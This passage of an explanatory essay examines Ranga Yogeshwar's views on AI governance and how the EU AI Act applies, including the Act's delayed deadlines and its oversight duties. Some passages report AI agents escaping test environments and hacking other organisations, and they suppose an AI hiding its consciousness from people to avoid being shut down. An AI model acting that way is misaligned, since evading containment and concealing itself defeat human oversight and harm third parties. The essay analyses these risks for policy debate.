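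The written inquiries behind it may have achieved more. Lemke and colleagues cite seven, and the government has to answer such inquiries, normally within two weeks. From one answer they concluded that the administration had rated its AI applications, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk throughout, and had not rated some at all. A written inquiry is less exciting than a national debate, but it comes close to what Yogeshwar calls "almost synchronous".

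### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty in any attempt to govern technology. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A legislator in 2005 could have imposed almost any rule on social networks, but had little idea which rules would be needed. Ten years later the problems were much clearer, but by then hundreds of millions of people used the networks to keep up friendships and run shops.

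Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Yogeshwar's continuous process fits this advice, as does the CDU/CSU's 2023 demand that the EU law allow adaptation to new technology at any time. Continuous debate can help with the lack of knowledge if someone supplies the facts. Companies hold most of them, so a parliament would have to make companies report failures.

Debate helps much less once people depend on a system. If a hospital has replaced its second radiologist with software, it can't quickly reverse that change, whatever a later debate concludes. Lawmakers would have to ensure in advance that such changes can be reversed, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep enough trained staff during the first years. This costs money, and Yogeshwar does not discuss who should pay.

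Another objection concerns the blame Yogeshwar puts on politicians. A reader of the magazine Krautreporter asked whether AI can be regulated at all, given that politics always lags hopelessly behind. In *Ist KI überhaupt regulierbar?*, Ruhdorfer (2026) replied in November that the lag arises because AI develops very fast and lawmaking is slow by nature, not because politicians are sleepy. Her answer contradicts what Yogeshwar told El País but agrees with what he told Telekom about slow structures.

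It also exposes a tension in his remedy, which calls for both more discussion and faster decisions. Lawmaking is slow partly because of debate, in which experts testify, the opposition objects and ministries rewrite their drafts, so anyone who asks for both has to explain how to get them.

German nuclear policy suggests that a parliament can decide quickly when the public has already debated an issue for a long time. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, which Yogeshwar covered on television, the Bundestag voted within four months, by 513 to 79, to end nuclear power by 2022. It could act so quickly because Germans had argued about reactors since the 1970s and every party knew the options. A long debate doesn't guarantee a wise decision, though, and many Germans still dispute this one. AI also changes far more in a few years than reactors did in decades, so arguments prepared in advance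 go out of date sooner.

Ruhdorfer also doubts whether decisions in Berlin or Brussels matter when the big AI companies are American and China is pressing ahead too. Drawing on a book by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, she adds that nobody can ban a technology once it exists. The medieval church failed to ban crossbows, and an Ottoman sultan tried to keep out the printing press. This objection doesn't apply to most of what Yogeshwar asks for, because he wants conditions on AI, not its abolition. Lebedjew reported that Yogeshwar called in October 2026 for saying "stop" in some places, which is closer to a ban, but he did not name the places. Ruhdorfer notes in her subtitle that regulation did work for nuclear weapons. Downloadable AI models are harder to control, though, because anyone can copy them, while inspectors can look for enrichment plants.

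### Giving citizens a part

Around 2016 Yogeshwar still hoped that the Internet would draw citizens into democracy. He had called it a "midwife for a democratic world", and he told Telekom that users can now respond as well as receive, and can organise in networks. He said the digital revolution would be democratic if it got citizens actively involved, but would otherwise incapacitate the democracy it was meant to strengthen. In the same interview he warned that others could use the data people leave behind to sort and score them, and that dictatorships could easily get hold of this tool. In Deutsche Telekom's *Ranga Yogeshwar on the opportunities and risks of digitization*, he wanted society to keep moving forward while asking "What do we like about this?" By 2018 he was talking to El País about echo chambers, in which people hear only those who think as they do.

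The Bundestag had already tried a version of his idea. From 2010 to 2013, its study commission on the Internet had 17 outside experts and invited the public to act as the eighteenth expert through an online platform. A few thousand people registered. Taking part was easy, but the platform attracted people who already cared about Internet policy, and most citizens never noticed it.

Citizens' panels avoid this by selecting members to resemble the population, often by lot, and giving them time and expert advice. Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers from Manchester held two such panels on AI in 2019, each with 18 members and lasting five days. The members compared three imaginary systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it explained its decisions. They had to choose a system for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening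 job applicants and criminal justice.

After five days of study, most of these ordinary people preferred accuracy to explanation for the two medical tasks. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. They argued that a rejected applicant can learn from the reasons and that bias is easier to find when a system's decisions are explained. Yogeshwar's interviews mostly leave out this distinction between tasks. The result supports his position that nobody should go to jail on the basis of an algorithm's output, but it counts against any general rule that society should reject systems it does not fully understand.

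The regulator used the results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. Other panels have had less effect. Belgium brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to influence the most important European decision on AI. The Bundestag's own citizens' assembly, on nutrition, made free school and nursery lunches its top recommendation in early 2024, but no federal law followed.

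The British panels had an advantage because a regulator was about to write something and wanted their answer first. A German panel on AI would need the same advantage, so the Bundestag would have to convene it before the government settles its position in Brussels and promise to answer each recommendation in public.

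## What does he want from European rules, and what have those rules done?

Yogeshwar's clearest documented comment on the EU's AI Act is a few sentences in his 2024 interview with NIM Insights. He wanted a more intensive debate about "guardrails" for AI and said the EU had already taken steps in that direction, above all with the Act, which he said laid down fundamental principles. He described human control as one of the central demands, although he said it "must seem almost illusory to us" given the systems' astonishing performance. He still insisted that people must always keep the power and, in the worst case, be able to pull the plug.

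The Act had only just begun to take effect when he praised it. It entered into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025.

Yogeshwar's demand makes sense as a condition for using AI at all, even though he calls it almost illusory. But if control is slipping away, an off switch may not be enough, and the consistent conclusion would be that some systems should not exist. He does not go that far in the interview.

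### AI that builds AI

He worries mainly because today's AI can influence the development of future AI. He said this is the first time people have faced a technology that can reinforce itself, with potentially explosive effects.

Suppose a company needs twelve months to develop a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The second takes six months and the third takes three, so the company completes six generations in under two years. But if every model also needs six months of computing that software cannot shorten, the company can never produce more than two generations a year. How explosive the process becomes depends on such bottlenecks, which Yogeshwar does not discuss.

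"For the first time" is an exaggeration, since engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades. Still, his concern is less speculative now than it was in 2024, because AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

He also asked whether AI could develop an agenda of its own. In the most extreme scenario, he said, AI might one day relate to people as people relate to farm animals. He added that if he were a particularly clever AI, he would hide his consciousness for as long as possible so that people would keep "feeding" him.

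Goals and consciousness are separate, though. A chess program plays to win but, as far as anyone knows, experiences nothing, and another system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way. Concealment is the more practical problem, because operators who see nothing wrong have no reason to shut the system down.

### What the Act requires

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It places almost no duties on most programs, such as spam filters. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. In an interview about AI and disinformation, Yogeshwar told DW Akademie that journalists should follow the classical rule of checking a fact three times. They will still need to do so under the Act, because people who use deepfakes to deceive are unlikely to disclose them.

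The Act prohibits some uses of AI. Employers may not use it to read their staff's emotions from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict, from a personality profile alone, that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public only in listed cases, such as the search for a kidnapping victim.

High-risk uses fall between these groups and include most of the systems Yogeshwar has complained about. One of his examples from 2018 was software that judged job applicants' optimism by their choice of words. The ban on reading emotions covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that analyses text remains legal. It counts as high-risk, however, because it helps to select staff.

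A company that wants to sell such a program in Germany must first work out what could go wrong, for instance that the program marks down people who write in a second language, and keep reducing such risks for as long as the product is in use. It must also examine its training data for bias, since a program trained on ten years of an employer's decisions would learn that employer's old preferences. It has to write technical documentation and build in automatic logs, which let an authority later reconstruct what happened. Employers who buy the program must get instructions that state its accuracy and limits.

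Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight. The company must design the program so that a recruiter can understand its abilities and limits, ignore or reverse a ranking, and stop the program with a button or a similar procedure. This is the closest the Act comes to Yogeshwar's plug. The design must also help recruiters remember that people tend to trust machines too much. Awareness is a weak defence, as the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions show. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon will probably follow the ranking, and the article does not set a minimum share of errors that recruiters must catch.

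The program must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. For hiring software, the company checks all of this itself. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. No outside inspector has to examine the program before it goes on sale.

The employer must also assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the program. Rejected applicants can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision. If the employer learns of a serious incident, it must notify the authorities, normally within 15 days.

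### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission wanted the duties to start once technical standards were ready, and by a final date at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

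| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers; disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts |

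The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected by the delay. These are very nearly the same examples Yogeshwar gave. The Act will therefore not require human oversight, which he called a central demand, for any of these uses until December 2027. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

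The omnibus also made the law stricter in places. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Legislators added the bans after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. The bans took effect less than a year later. That is quick for EU law and counts somewhat against Yogeshwar's complaint about slow politics, though it helped that a suitable bill was already under negotiation.

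Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two other changes. Companies get a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, since checking whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, also gets a larger role in enforcement.

For most high-risk systems, however, enforcement is up to national authorities. According to Science Media Center, the ministry draft of Germany's implementing law dates from September 2025, a month after the deadline for naming those authorities. The bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026 gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, and puts BaFin, the financial supervisor, in charge of AI in financial services. Under this plan, complaints about a hiring program and complaints about a bank's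 credit score would go to different authorities.

### General-purpose models and the legal plug

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come closest to what Yogeshwar fears. Article 14 applies to them only if someone builds them into a high-risk system. Their developers have separate duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used in training, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents.

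The Act's introductory recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, mention the risk that models could copy themselves or train other models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 asks companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Each signatory largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself and order a company to restrict one or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order is a limited off switch, because it would not shut down a model running in an American data centre, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

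These powers are facing their first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

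The Act exempts research, so much will depend on what counts as research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have disputed that the Act covers this.

This question matters more to Yogeshwar's argument than the size of any fine. A company can use a model for months to develop its successor before selling either. If the exemption covers such work, AI could go on building AI largely outside the Act, which would apply only once the result went on sale.

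### Do the rules hold European firms back?

Many in business and politics think Europe already regulates too much. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU's approach to technology companies hinders innovation. He counted around 100 laws aimed at the sector and more than 270 regulators. A year later, he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems.

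Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, said in June 2025 that Europe was "unnecessarily delaying its AI future with excessive regulation", according to RTÉ's *Bosch CEO warns Europe against over-regulating AI*. Bosch still planned to invest another 2.5 billion euros in AI by the end of 2027. Jarek Kutyłowski, founder of the Cologne translation company DeepL, also considers the AI Act a hindrance, and Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025) quotes him in its title.

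*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper that draws on interviews, describes how the AI Act overlaps with laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small companies often struggle to find out which rules apply to a product and how to show that they comply with all of them. In an interview for Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act*, however, Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO credits the Act with creating a clear framework.

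When NIM asked Yogeshwar whether European companies could become neutral providers of AI, he attributed their absence to a lack of money and computing power and did not mention regulation. The timing supports his explanation, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, when American companies had already led for years. Draghi's report also supports it, putting venture capital for AI in 2023 at about 8 billion dollars in the EU and 68 billion in the United States. But older rules, such as the data protection law of 2018, may have discouraged some investors, so the timing alone does not settle the dispute.

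Yogeshwar's claim that no company able to train large models was based in Europe overlooked Mistral, a Paris start-up that had already trained several by 2024. In October 2026 it released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but it still trails the American and Chinese leaders. Mistral also complicates the case for the Act, because its chief executive was among the business leaders who asked the EU in July 2025 to pause the Act's main duties for two years.

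The gap in computing power remains wide. In October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with the American chip maker Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. Amazon alone had said in February that it would invest about 200 billion dollars that year, much of it in AI. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the partnership sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. They saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications.

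*Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in November that the Commission, too, now backs industrial uses of AI over the development of Europe's own top models. This makes the critics' objection more serious than Yogeshwar's answer suggests. A shortage of computing power explains why Europe has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it doesn't address the problem of a machine builder who has to show that one product complies with three overlapping laws. The high-risk duties will apply to applications from 2027, and unclear rules could harm Europe most there.

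### Who wrote the rules

Elected politicians shaped the Act considerably. In October 2021 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for bans on facial recognition and predictive policing. Fanta, Köver and Dinges discussed the resolution on netzpolitik.org's podcast. Parliament got only part of what it wanted, because the member states insisted on exceptions for the police. It approved the final law on 13 March 2024, after what Nover calls a five-year effort in *How to govern the unknown*. National parliaments, including the Bundestag, had much less influence.

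Citizens had very little say in the AI Act. The Commission held a public consultation in 2020, before it drafted the law, and received 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406 of them, in a union of some 450 million people, and companies and business associations sent 352. Anyone could take part, but those who did were people who follow Commission consultations.

Some of the most important details are still open, and voters have even less influence over them. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, and technical standards will define what that means in practice. Private standards bodies write these standards in committees where many of the experts come from companies. A product that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the law. Legislators delayed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have these standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital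 Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Citizens who want a say in how many good applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject would have to raise it with a standards committee.
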